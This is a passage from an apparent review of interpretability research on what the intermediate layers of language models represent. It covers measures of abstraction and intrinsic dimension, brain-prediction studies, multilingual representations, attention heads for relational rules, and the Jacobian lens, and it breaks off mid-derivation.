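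The tasks test abstraction only indirectly. A classifier could sort film reviews by looking for words such as "terrible", without any independence from wording. Three of the seven measures that Skean and colleagues computed at each layer come closer to the definition. For these, they made two damaged versions of a text, for example by swapping characters, and checked whether the activations for the two versions stayed close to each other and apart from those for other texts. Of the other four, three describe how widely the activations spread, and one, curvature, describes how sharply the path from token to token turns. In Pythia-410M, two of the damage-based measures and curvature tracked the task scores most closely. This supports a link between good embeddings and insensitivity to surface form, although a typing error is a much smaller change than a paraphrase.

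The last layer does worse partly because it has to produce the next token, which may have little to do with the meaning of the text. Lei and Cooper trained probes to read an element's group in the periodic table. The probes still worked well in the late layers when a prompt ended just before the answer, but much less well when the prompt was a question, which the model would typically start answering with a word like "The".

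Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions were most accurate at 25 to 75 percent of depth. The logit lens gave few correct answers until 40 to 60 percent of depth and then improved towards the top. Part of this difference may arise because the lens works poorly at earlier layers.

### Compression and expansion at the same depth

Skean and colleagues also found that Pythia's middle layers compress text. Their main measure, prompt entropy, takes the vectors of all the tokens in one text and reflects how many directions they spread over. If $p_j$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $j$-th principal direction, the entropy is

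$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

With 20 equal shares, the entropy $S$ is $\log 20$, so $e^S$ is 20. If one direction has nearly the entire total, $S$ is close to 0. In Pythia, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, and the dip was deeper in larger models. In BERT, entropy stayed high in all layers.

The researchers attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token only from the ones before it, whereas BERT can use the words on both sides. They found a similar dip in AIM, an image model that predicts a picture patch by patch. But Mamba is also autoregressive, and its entropy was much flatter, so autoregressive training can't be the whole explanation.

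Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found what looks like the opposite. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of activations varies, and it rose to a peak at intermediate depth. Their estimator, GRIDE, works with distances between neighbours. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly as $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

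$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log\,(r_{2k}/r_k)}.$$

Reaching twice as many neighbours means going about 41 percent further in 2 dimensions but only 3.5 percent further in 20. GRIDE finds the dimension $d$ that best fits the distance ratios across all the points.

Cheng and colleagues applied it to the last tokens of 10,000 texts of 20 tokens each, in five models with 32 layers. The dimension was in the tens, although each vector has 4,096 numbers. In four of the models, the peak lasted from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, or roughly 20 to 60 percent of depth. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak isn't just the result of the last position collecting information from many earlier words.

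Probing results link the peak to abstraction. Near the peak, probes were less accurate at recovering a sentence's length and words, while probes for grammar and coherence reached their best or nearly best accuracy. In later layers, the grammar and coherence probes mostly stayed accurate, but the specific words became easier to recover again, probably because the model was preparing its output. The return of this surface information makes the later layers less abstract under the two-part definition, even though the meaning is still readable.

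The compression and the expansion are compatible because they concern different sets of points. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. The tokens of each text could lie close to one line while the last tokens of different texts spread out in many directions.

Most of the compression comes from a single token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the vector at the first position, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, becomes enormous in the early layers and stays enormous through the middle ones. If $M$ is its squared length and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, their theorem implies that a single direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length.

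Suppose a text has 20 tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. The effective number of directions, $e^S$, is 20. If the first vector becomes 43 times as long, its share of the total squared length rises to 99 percent and $e^S$ falls to about 1.1, although the other 19 vectors haven't changed. Such a change would not affect the GRIDE estimates of Cheng and colleagues, because they used only the last token of each text.

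To confirm the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds at the first position in Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In an autoregressive transformer, the first position can't receive information from later tokens. If it always contains the same marker, its vector is the same for every text, so the dip in entropy is weak evidence about how the model represents meaning.

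Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nevertheless believe that compression helps the middle layers with embedding tasks, because compression and the best embedding results occur at the same depth. But Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers also did best in BERT and Mamba, which compress much less. A more direct test would be to prevent the first token's vector from growing and then repeat the embedding tasks.

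Studies disagree about how intrinsic dimension relates to meaning. According to Cheng and colleagues, an earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues associated meaning with layers of low intrinsic dimension after the first peak. That study examined only one language model on one dataset. It also averaged over all the tokens in a text and used a different kind of classifier to detect meaning, which may explain part of the disagreement.

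### Why intermediate layers best predict brain activity

Neuroscientists have also found intermediate layers useful for predicting brain activity. In a typical experiment, people listen to stories in a brain scanner, and a language model processes the same words. For each layer, researchers fit a linear map from the model's activations to the signal at each point in the brain, and measure how well its predictions correlate with the responses to new stories. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used fMRI, a scanning method based on blood flow, and 22 of them used this kind of mapping.

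*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) found that the best layer of a language model for predicting brain activity was at 40 to 70 percent of depth, while the last layer was always best at predicting the next word. This is evidence against the theory that brains and language models resemble each other because both constantly predict the next word. If that theory were right, the same layers should be best at both tasks. The study used six language models and three speech models, with fMRI data from three people who each heard about 20 hours of stories and electrode recordings from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast.

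Intrinsic dimension was a better guide to how well a layer predicts fMRI signals. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.82 and 0.94 in five of the six language models, but 0.33 in Pythia-160M. Any two smooth curves that rise and fall at similar depths will correlate strongly, so the positions of the peaks are more informative. The peaks were usually no more than one layer apart. As Pythia 6.9B trained, its dimension peak moved and settled at layer 13 of 32, which was also the layer that best predicted fMRI signals.

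High dimension alone doesn't make features good predictors of brain activity. Random features with dimensions above 150 gave predictions that correlated with the fMRI signal at only about 0.04, while the best model layers had lower dimensions but reached correlations above 0.1. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that the middle layers match the brain because both represent the meaning of language in rich detail, and that later layers match it less well as they narrow this meaning down to a prediction. They also trained a speech model directly on fMRI data, which increased both its intrinsic dimension and the semantic information that probes could read from it. This is their only evidence from changing a model, and it doesn't involve a language model.

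According to the review by López-Cardona and colleagues, larger models often predict brain activity better, but Lin and colleagues found that this advantage shrank or even reversed once they controlled for the length of the vectors. Comparisons between the layers of one model avoid this possible problem because all the layers have vectors of the same length. Brain prediction is still indirect evidence of abstraction, since a linear map can use anything that correlates with what a person is hearing. In the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, prediction did not follow intrinsic dimension in the same way.

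### The same sentence in several languages

Translation tests the definition more directly, because it changes nearly all of a text's surface and keeps its meaning. A common tool for such comparisons is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose a researcher runs a model on many English sentences and on their French translations. The activations at one layer form two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per sentence. After subtracting the mean from each column, the researcher computes

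$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to listing how similar every English sentence is to every other, doing the same for the French ones, and measuring how well the two lists agree. A value of 1 means that they agree up to scale, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

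CKA can also compare layers that differ in size or come from different models. Cheng and colleagues used it to check their own similarity measure, and the two gave broadly similar results. Different models tended to represent texts most similarly in the layers around their dimension peaks.

A layer can have a high CKA between two languages and still encode which language the input is in. If the French activations were the English ones plus a constant vector $v$, subtracting the means would remove $v$ and CKA would be exactly 1, but a probe along $v$ could still identify the language every time.

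*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) applies a similar method to Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. For each sentence, the researchers found the five nearest neighbours among the sentences in the same language, then counted how many stayed the same after translation. The overlap between English and each of four other languages (Italian, Dutch, Japanese and Korean) was greatest in the middle layers. Like CKA, this method is unaffected by a constant shift between languages.

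According to *LangFIR* (2026), Dumas and colleagues used activation patching in 2025 to separate information about a concept from information about its language in intermediate layers. *LangFIR* also describes a 2024 finding by Wendler and colleagues that the shared representations in Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, lie close to English. Some researchers have concluded from such results that models translate other languages into English to reason.

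However, a shared representation does not require English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese still developed a representation that the languages shared. Across the paper's models, features in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, while those in early and late layers were more specific to particular languages. The paper calls the shared space "a fundamental architectural property", but the models it compared differed in training data, not in architecture.

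Results from 2026 differ on which layers contain language-specific information. *LangFIR* cites work by Gurgurov and colleagues that found language-specific structure mostly in later layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that these features are "everywhere", although its researchers had expected classifiers to identify a text's language better in the first and last layers than in between. The example of the constant shift shows how both findings could be correct. A middle layer can arrange sentences by meaning and still mark the language of each one, which is information the model needs to reply in the right language.

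### One concept, several peaks

Most of these measurements combine many texts and many kinds of content. Such an average can have a single peak even when individual concepts do not. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, therefore followed seven concepts separately through 35 models. For each concept, such as negation or credibility, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts and measured their separation at every layer $\ell$,

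$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\operatorname{tr} \Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr} \Sigma_B)}}.$$

The measure divides the distance between the two groups' average activations by the typical spread within a group. Henry split each curve at the low points between its peaks and found an average of 2.20 regions per concept in each model. In OPT-2.7B, for example, causation had peaks at 3, 12 and 72 percent of depth. When a concept had both an early and a late peak, different directions separated the texts at the two depths. The average cosine similarity between these directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, where 1 would mean the same direction.

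The number of regions depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. In GPT-2 XL, Henry found 7 regions for the seven concepts when a peak had to stand out by at least 10 percent of the curve's maximum, and 10 regions when the threshold was 0.5 percent. The width of the regions also depends partly on the method, which assigns every layer to some region. The main peaks depend less on these choices, and in GPT-2 XL they ranged from 27 percent of depth for negation to 94 percent for credibility.

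It is less clear whether concepts follow the same order in different models. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported a moderately consistent order, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. Henry could not reproduce this for the August version and got 0.05, although another way of choosing each concept's main region gave 0.43. In the revised paper, Henry confirms none of the seven predictions made before the analysis. All the test sentences came from a single language model, so the results may partly reflect that model's version of each concept.

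A layer can also separate two sets of texts without representing the concept abstractly. If the doubtful texts often contain "allegedly", a layer can separate them from credible ones by that word alone. Henry checked for this by comparing the separating directions with the embeddings of related words, and found almost no similarity at either the early or the late peaks. The early peaks could still depend on wording less directly, so Henry's results don't rule out that representations are least dependent on wording in the middle layers. The results do count against assigning each concept to a single layer, or all concepts to the same depth.

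"Abstract" can also mean more general, as "bird" is more general than "sparrow". *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs* (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested whether more general concepts occur in later layers. They used activation patching on six models, with 241 concepts from hierarchies of animals, foods and trees. In one example, the model first reads "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and then "The color of a cherry is". They replaced the activations for "cherry" at one layer with those for "turmeric" and measured how much the score of "yellow" rose. They repeated this at every layer, took the five layers with the largest effects, and averaged their depths, giving more weight to larger effects.

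The narrower concept usually came first. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category, it came first in 61 to 78 percent of comparisons, where chance would give about 50 percent. The results ranged from 22 percent for trees in Llama-2-7B to 89 percent for trees in Gemma-2-9B. Patching single attention heads showed no consistent order.

Almeida and colleagues describe the concepts as "stored" in these layers, but patching alone can't show that. In the percentages, a narrower concept also counts as earlier even if the difference is a fraction of a layer, so they don't show that the levels of a hierarchy occupy separate parts of the stack. A general concept also isn't necessarily more independent of wording than a specific one. "Animal" and "dog" both have translations and synonyms, and a model could represent either independently of the word used.

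## Is relational reasoning done in the middle layers?

A model can represent "cherry" or "animal" without regard to the surrounding words, but most reasoning depends on how things relate to one another. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words, but both follow the rule ABBA, in which the third word repeats the second and the fourth repeats the first.

Zhang and colleagues used such sequences, along with maths problems, to argue that abstract reasoning happens mainly in the middle layers. This could mean that relational rules are readable in the middle layers, that the middle layers compute them, or that only the middle layers do. A probe can support the first and weakest claim, but the third and strongest also requires evidence that early and late layers contribute nothing essential.

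### Recognising a rule in new words

Zhang and colleagues chose two non-overlapping sets of words and six four-word rules: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. For each rule, they built 20 prompts from each set, with each prompt containing two complete examples of the rule and the first three words of a third. They ran Qwen3-8B-Base on the prompts and trained a probe at each layer to predict the rule from the activations at the last position. They trained the probes on one set of words and tested them on the other, then did the reverse, so a probe that had only learned to associate particular words with a rule would fail.

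The probes use only what each layer adds to the residual stream, $a_\ell + m_\ell$, which largely excludes what earlier layers added. The rule was easiest to decode from the middle layers' additions. A separate probe for the last visible word became less accurate at about the same depths. The middle layers therefore add more information about the rule and less about the word, rather than more information of every kind.

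However, the stream can still contain the word's identity from earlier layers, and it must contain the words somewhere for the model to eventually answer "oil" rather than "A". The rule probe can also partly succeed without information from the completed examples. The six rules have only three beginnings (AAB, ABA and ABB), each shared by two rules, so a probe that detected only which words repeat in the unfinished example could be right half the time, compared with one in six for random guessing. Only accuracy above 50 percent shows that a layer's addition also reflects the completed examples.

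The researchers also used CKA to compare the two vocabularies, and the similarity rose in the middle layers. The comparison mixed rules of three and four words, so prompt length may account for some of the similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell at similar depths, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found a peak there. But Zhang and colleagues measured the model's successive states as it answered 50 maths problems, and Cheng and colleagues compared thousands of unrelated texts.

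### Heads that combine and heads that preserve

Zhang and colleagues also looked for attention heads that combine information from several sources. Their method comes from *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), and relies on a distinction between synergy and redundancy.

Suppose two people each flip a coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the answer, but together they settle it. This is synergy. If both people look at the same coin and the question is how it landed, either of them can answer. This is redundancy. Let $I(Y;X)$ be the number of bits of information that $X$ gives about $Y$. For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$, the method defines

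$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(Y;X_1),\, I(Y;X_2)\},$$

$$\text{Syn} = I(Y;X_1,X_2) - I(Y;X_1) - I(Y;X_2) + \text{Red}.$$

For the matching coins, redundancy is 0 and synergy is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ bit. For the shared coin, redundancy is 1 and synergy is $1 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 0$.

To apply this to attention heads, the researchers record one number for each head $i$ at each generated token $t$: the length of the head's output vector, which can be called its strength $s_i(t)$. For a pair of heads, the sources are their strengths at one token and the targets are their strengths at the next. The preservation score measures information that either head carries about the next strength of either head:

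$$P_{ij} = \min_{p,q \in \{i,j\}} I\big(s_p(t);\, s_q(t+1)\big).$$

The composition score $C_{ij}$ applies the subtraction in the synergy formula at both tokens. It leaves only information that the two heads carry jointly at token $t$ and still carry jointly at $t+1$. Averaging over a head's pairings with all $N-1$ other heads gives its overall orientation,

$$O_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \big(C_{ij} - P_{ij}\big),$$

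which is positive for composition-oriented heads and negative for preservation-oriented ones.

Zhang and colleagues computed these scores while Qwen3-8B-Base answered ten grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. Composition-oriented heads were most common in the middle layers and preservation-oriented heads in the outer ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had found the same arrangement in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. They call the middle region a "synergistic core" and compare it to brain regions where different streams of information converge. In Pythia-1B, the arrangement was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it.

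It is less clear that the scores measure reasoning, because a head's strength leaves out what it writes. A head that copies "cat" and one that copies "dog" equally strongly look identical, a simplification that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge.

The composition score can also be high when nothing is combined. Suppose the strength of each of two heads gives $b$ bits about its own next value and none about the other head's. The preservation score is then 0, because the minimum includes the pairings between the two heads. The composition score is $2b$, which is all the information there is, so two unrelated heads would count as composition-oriented. The middle layers may stand out partly because their heads vary more independently.

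The region's location also depends on which part of the layer researchers measure. Zhang and colleagues found that the composition score rose gradually towards the later middle layers when they used the MLP outputs of whole layers. A sharper region appeared in the middle-to-late layers once they added the attention outputs.

The region also varied between models. It lay in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen3-4B and was broader in Qwen3-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads of both kinds alternated across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma3-12B the pattern was noisy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the early position in Qwen3-4B to its having fewer layers, but it has 36, the same number as Qwen3-8B. They count all these results as support for a reasoning stage in the interior layers. That claim excludes only the outermost layers, so it is much weaker than a claim that reasoning occurs at a particular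 relative depth.

### What happens when these heads are removed

To test whether the composition-oriented heads matter, Zhang and colleagues removed a growing number of heads from Gemma3-12B-IT, a post-trained model, and measured how many GSM8K problems it still solved. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most composition-oriented heads first and slowest when they removed the most preservation-oriented heads first. Removing heads at random had an intermediate effect. They report the same broad pattern in the Qwen and Llama models.

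Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar order when they added random noise to a quarter of the heads. Accuracy on competition maths problems fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

These experiments show that the scores identify heads that matter for maths, but not why those heads matter. If a head varies independently because it does something no other head does, removing it will do more harm whether or not it combines information. Depth is another possible explanation, because composition-oriented heads are mostly in the middle layers. Removing them first concentrates the removals there, while random removal spreads them across all layers. A better control would remove the same number of low-scoring heads from the same layers.

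Zhang and colleagues tested depth more directly, with the same kind of layer-skipping experiment as Csordás and colleagues. Skipping middle layers tended to have the largest effect on what later layers added, even when the researchers skipped a layer only while the model read the question and not while it wrote the answer. The middle layers must therefore write information at the question's tokens that the model uses later. That information could concern relations, but the result would be the same if it were anything else the answer needs.

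Another measure of importance gives a similar region. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimates each head's Shapley value, its average contribution to all possible groups of heads. On 500 GSM8K problems, the most important heads in TinyLlama were in layers 8 to 16 of 22, or about 36 to 73 percent of depth.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested where further training helps most. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and updated only half of the heads. Training the more synergistic half worked better than training a random half or the redundant half. Over five runs of each kind, its average advantage was about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs when compared with the random half, and about 5 times when compared with the redundant half. When the model instead learned to imitate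 worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. These results are evidence about where reinforcement learning is effective, but they don't establish where the model's existing ability is stored. They also give only a rough location, because half of the heads is a large part of the model.

### Three steps at three depths

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of relational reasoning, in which different steps happen at different depths. The study tested Llama3-70B on rules such as ABA and ABB. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made from randomly chosen tokens. The model completed 95 percent of the prompts correctly.

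The researchers used activation patching to separate a word's role from its identity. A shortened version with one example shows how:

- Under the rule ABA, "cat dog cat" precedes "oil pig", so the answer is "oil".
- Under the rule ABB, "dog cat cat" precedes "pig oil", so the answer is again "oil".

Both examples end in "cat", but it has role A in one prompt and role B in the other. Now suppose the researchers copy activations from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If these carry the word "cat" or the answer "oil", nothing should change, because both prompts share them. If they carry the role, the model should complete "oil pig" as ABB and answer "pig". The score for a component is the resulting change in the model's preference for the new answer $y'$ over the old answer $y$,

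$$s = \big[f^*(y') - f^*(y)\big] - \big[f(y') - f(y)\big],$$

where $f$ gives the logits in the normal run and $f^*$ those in the patched run.

Yang and colleagues used this method to find two groups of heads, which they call symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example and mark the last one as A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, use the examples to predict which role comes next. With a different patching test, which kept the rule but swapped the words, they found retrieval heads in later layers, which fetch the word that has the predicted role. For "oil pig" under ABA, the induction heads would predict A and the retrieval heads would fetch "oil".

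Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. As a control, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get a comparable effect. This comparison rules out the depth-based explanation that the maths experiments leave open. Since removing any one kind of head was enough, the early and late steps are as necessary as the intermediate one.

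The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were most alike when the role was the same, but they were also somewhat more alike when the word was the same, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models, like people, sometimes reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form.

The induction heads largely overlapped with heads already known to write function vectors, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The correlation between the two scores was 0.82. Researchers have since found the same three kinds of heads in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, though the evidence in GPT-2 is less clear.

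The mechanism seems to be present even when a model performs badly, and additional examples appear to strengthen it. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the three steps in three model families and detected them well before accuracy became high. Copying activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with none raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent. Copying them into prompts with one example raised it from 17 to 88 percent.

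### Abstraction without a middle

Other models can do this reasoning at different depths from Llama3-70B. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch to complete ABA and ABB sequences. In these models, three heads in layer 1 identified the rule by computing the words' roles. The models kept both candidate words in the residual stream at the last position, rather than using separate induction and retrieval heads. Later layers then applied the rule by gradually rotating the activations so that the output step could read the correct word. Probes showed that this change happened in the middle layers.

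Whether a model learned the rule depended mainly on its training data. Li and Webb tested whether a model had learned it by adding the difference between the average activations for the two rules at the third word of the example, then counting how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. Models trained with a vocabulary of 50 tokens never switched, even after reaching 95 percent accuracy, while those trained with 500 or more tokens switched almost every time. A small vocabulary probably let the model rely on statistics of particular tokens, although much longer training eventually produced the abstract solution with a small vocabulary too. Changes to the attention mechanism made little difference, and even networks without attention learned abstract roles.

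*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer transformer can learn abstract templates. Such a model has no middle layers, so relational abstraction doesn't inherently require them. But these networks only had to learn sequence patterns. A general language model also uses its lowest layers to join pieces of words, which may delay rule recognition until later layers.

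### A stable set of directions from the midpoint

Repeated words are a very simple kind of relation. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to ordinary language, in which a model reads a description and names the object. The prompt first gives example descriptions paired with the correct words. With 1,854 objects, Llama-3.1 70B was right 75 percent of the time after one example and 88 percent after 24.

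Xu and colleagues compared the directions in which activations at the last position varied most in each layer. These directions changed quickly until about layers 36 to 40 of 80, then stayed similar for most of the remaining layers. The researchers used the middle and late layers to extract a shared "conceptual subspace", a limited set of directions in which the objects kept nearly the same arrangement from layer to layer. When the prompt contained more examples, the arrangement also varied less between different sets of examples.

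To test whether the model uses this subspace, they replaced either the descriptions or the words in the examples with wrong ones. They then restored only the part of the activations that lies in the subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto it, the patched activation is

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{spoiled}} + P\,(x_{\text{intact}} - x_{\text{spoiled}}).$$

The measure of success is the share of the lost log-probability of the correct word that the patch recovers,

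$$\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{spoiled}}}{\log p_{\text{intact}} - \log p_{\text{spoiled}}}.$$

With 24 examples, recovery was highest around layer 40, halfway through the model. It reached 91 percent when the descriptions were wrong and 88 percent when the words were wrong, far higher than with random subspaces of the same size.

By the midpoint, the stream at the last position contains almost everything the model needs from the examples. Layer 40 didn't necessarily compute it, because restoring the stream there also restores the results of the 39 layers before it, as in the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. Xu and colleagues conclude that heads in early-to-middle layers build the subspace and that later layers use it to produce the answer. They extracted the subspace only from layers where the main directions had already settled, so their method would miss an earlier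 representation of the same concepts along different directions.

### From single items to analogies

If models build complex relations out of simpler ones, probes should detect properties of single items first, relations between two items in later layers, and larger structures in layers after that. Bogdan (2025) tested this with probes on the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3B in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*.

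Properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2 to 7 (7 to 25 percent of depth). Relations between two items were most readable in layers 8 to 12 (29 to 43 percent). In one of these tests, a probe for whether an animal would eat a given food was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse. Analogies between two pairs were most readable in layers 10 to 15 (36 to 54 percent). The hardest test compared "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" with a version that ended in "a chicken and an egg". Both halves of the faulty version contain related words, so the probe could detect the fault only if the activations reflected a comparison between the halves.

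This supports the expected order, although the peaks for pairs and analogies overlap. But complexity may not be the only reason for the order. When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated text after each item or relation and read the activations at the end, the layer where the original content was most readable shifted deeper, even for simple properties of one object. Putting the same text before the content had almost no effect. The depth at which content is most readable therefore depends partly on whether the information had to move from earlier words, which could also help explain why analogies peak later than single items.

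The pattern was different in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Pairs and analogies were most readable in layers 12 to 16 (15 to 20 percent of depth) and again in layers 25 to 33 (31 to 41 percent), and less readable in between. Bogdan suggests that the larger model may have two hierarchies, one for phrases and one for the wider context, but calls this speculative.

Between about layers 40 and 70, how easily relations could be read from the attention outputs rose and fell from one layer to the next, and the peaks fell at largely the same layers in different experiments. Neighbouring layers may therefore specialise in different things, which an average over the middle layers would hide. Bogdan attributes these patterns to scale, but the study tested only one model of each size, and the larger one was a post-trained model from a different release.

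### Different rules and different models

Logical rules are another source of variation. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then replaced one word's activations after a chosen layer and checked whether the answer changed to match the new word. For example, in "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activations for "happy" with those for "great".

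In GPT-2, it did so about 50 percent of the time in the first layer but only about 5 percent from layer 6 of 12. By then, later computation depended little on the activations at that word. The drop came around layer 4 in DeepSeek and layer 7 in Gemma. For rules such as "All blue things are nice", the figure was at least about 40 percent at every layer in all three models. Chauhan and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep using universal rules in all their layers.

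When the change at "nice" is made in the last layer, no later layer can carry it to the position where the model answers. If that is the last position, as it normally is in such models, the replacement can't affect the answer. The 40 percent figure at that layer would then have to come from questions whose expected answer is the same with or without the change. So the contrast between the two kinds of rules may partly reflect how the questions were chosen.

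Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activations after one layer with those from another. On prompts with reasoning rules, the middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were hard to replace, while DeepSeek's layers became more interchangeable. Layers were generally less replaceable for if-then rules than for universal rules. All three models were small and had specialised training, so the results can't be extended to large models, but they do show that not all transformers have middle layers that are hard to replace.

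### Position in the text matters as well as depth

There is good evidence that relational rules can be read from the middle layers, especially from the probes that transfer between vocabularies. There is also good evidence that these layers do some of the computing, at least for short rules, because removing particular heads there destroys the model's ability to apply them, while removing other heads from the same layers doesn't. The evidence is weaker for maths problems because it doesn't separate relational reasoning from everything else a worked solution requires. In the tasks whose steps researchers have traced, layers outside the middle also do some of the reasoning.

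Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn words into relational structure, while Yang and colleagues assign that step to early layers. The most likely explanation is that they looked at different positions in the text. Yang and colleagues found early abstraction at the last word of each complete example. At the end of the prompt, their patching detected the role only in intermediate layers, after the induction heads had moved it to that position. Zhang and colleagues ran their probes only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed the rule appearing in earlier layers at other positions. Running the same cross-vocabulary probe at the last word of each complete example would test this. If Yang and colleagues are right, the probe should succeed well before the middle layers.

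## What is the middle-layer workspace found in Claude models?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They searched each layer for any concept that the model could put into a word, whereas the studies of relational reasoning looked for content chosen in advance, such as the rule ABBA or the role of a word. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such concepts in the first third of the layers and many in a long band after it. Changing these concepts often changed the model's answers to questions that take several steps.

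Gurnee and colleagues call this band a workspace, after global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can use. The researchers compare only how the two workspaces function and take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

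### How the Jacobian lens works

An early layer may represent a concept along a direction that the model's output step doesn't decode, in which case the logit lens misses it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how the later layers would transform that direction.

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The later layers respond, and the final stream changes at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the change is nearly proportional to it:

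$$\Delta x_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian, and it differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to those used in training:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

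They then apply the output step, in which $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the usual rescaling:

$$\text{lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x_\ell)\big).$$

In practice, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the word lists noisier.

The relation to the logit lens follows from the additive structure of the stream. At a single position, the final stream is $x_\ell$ plus everything that later layers add, so

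$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial (a_k + m_k)}{\partial x_\ell}.$$

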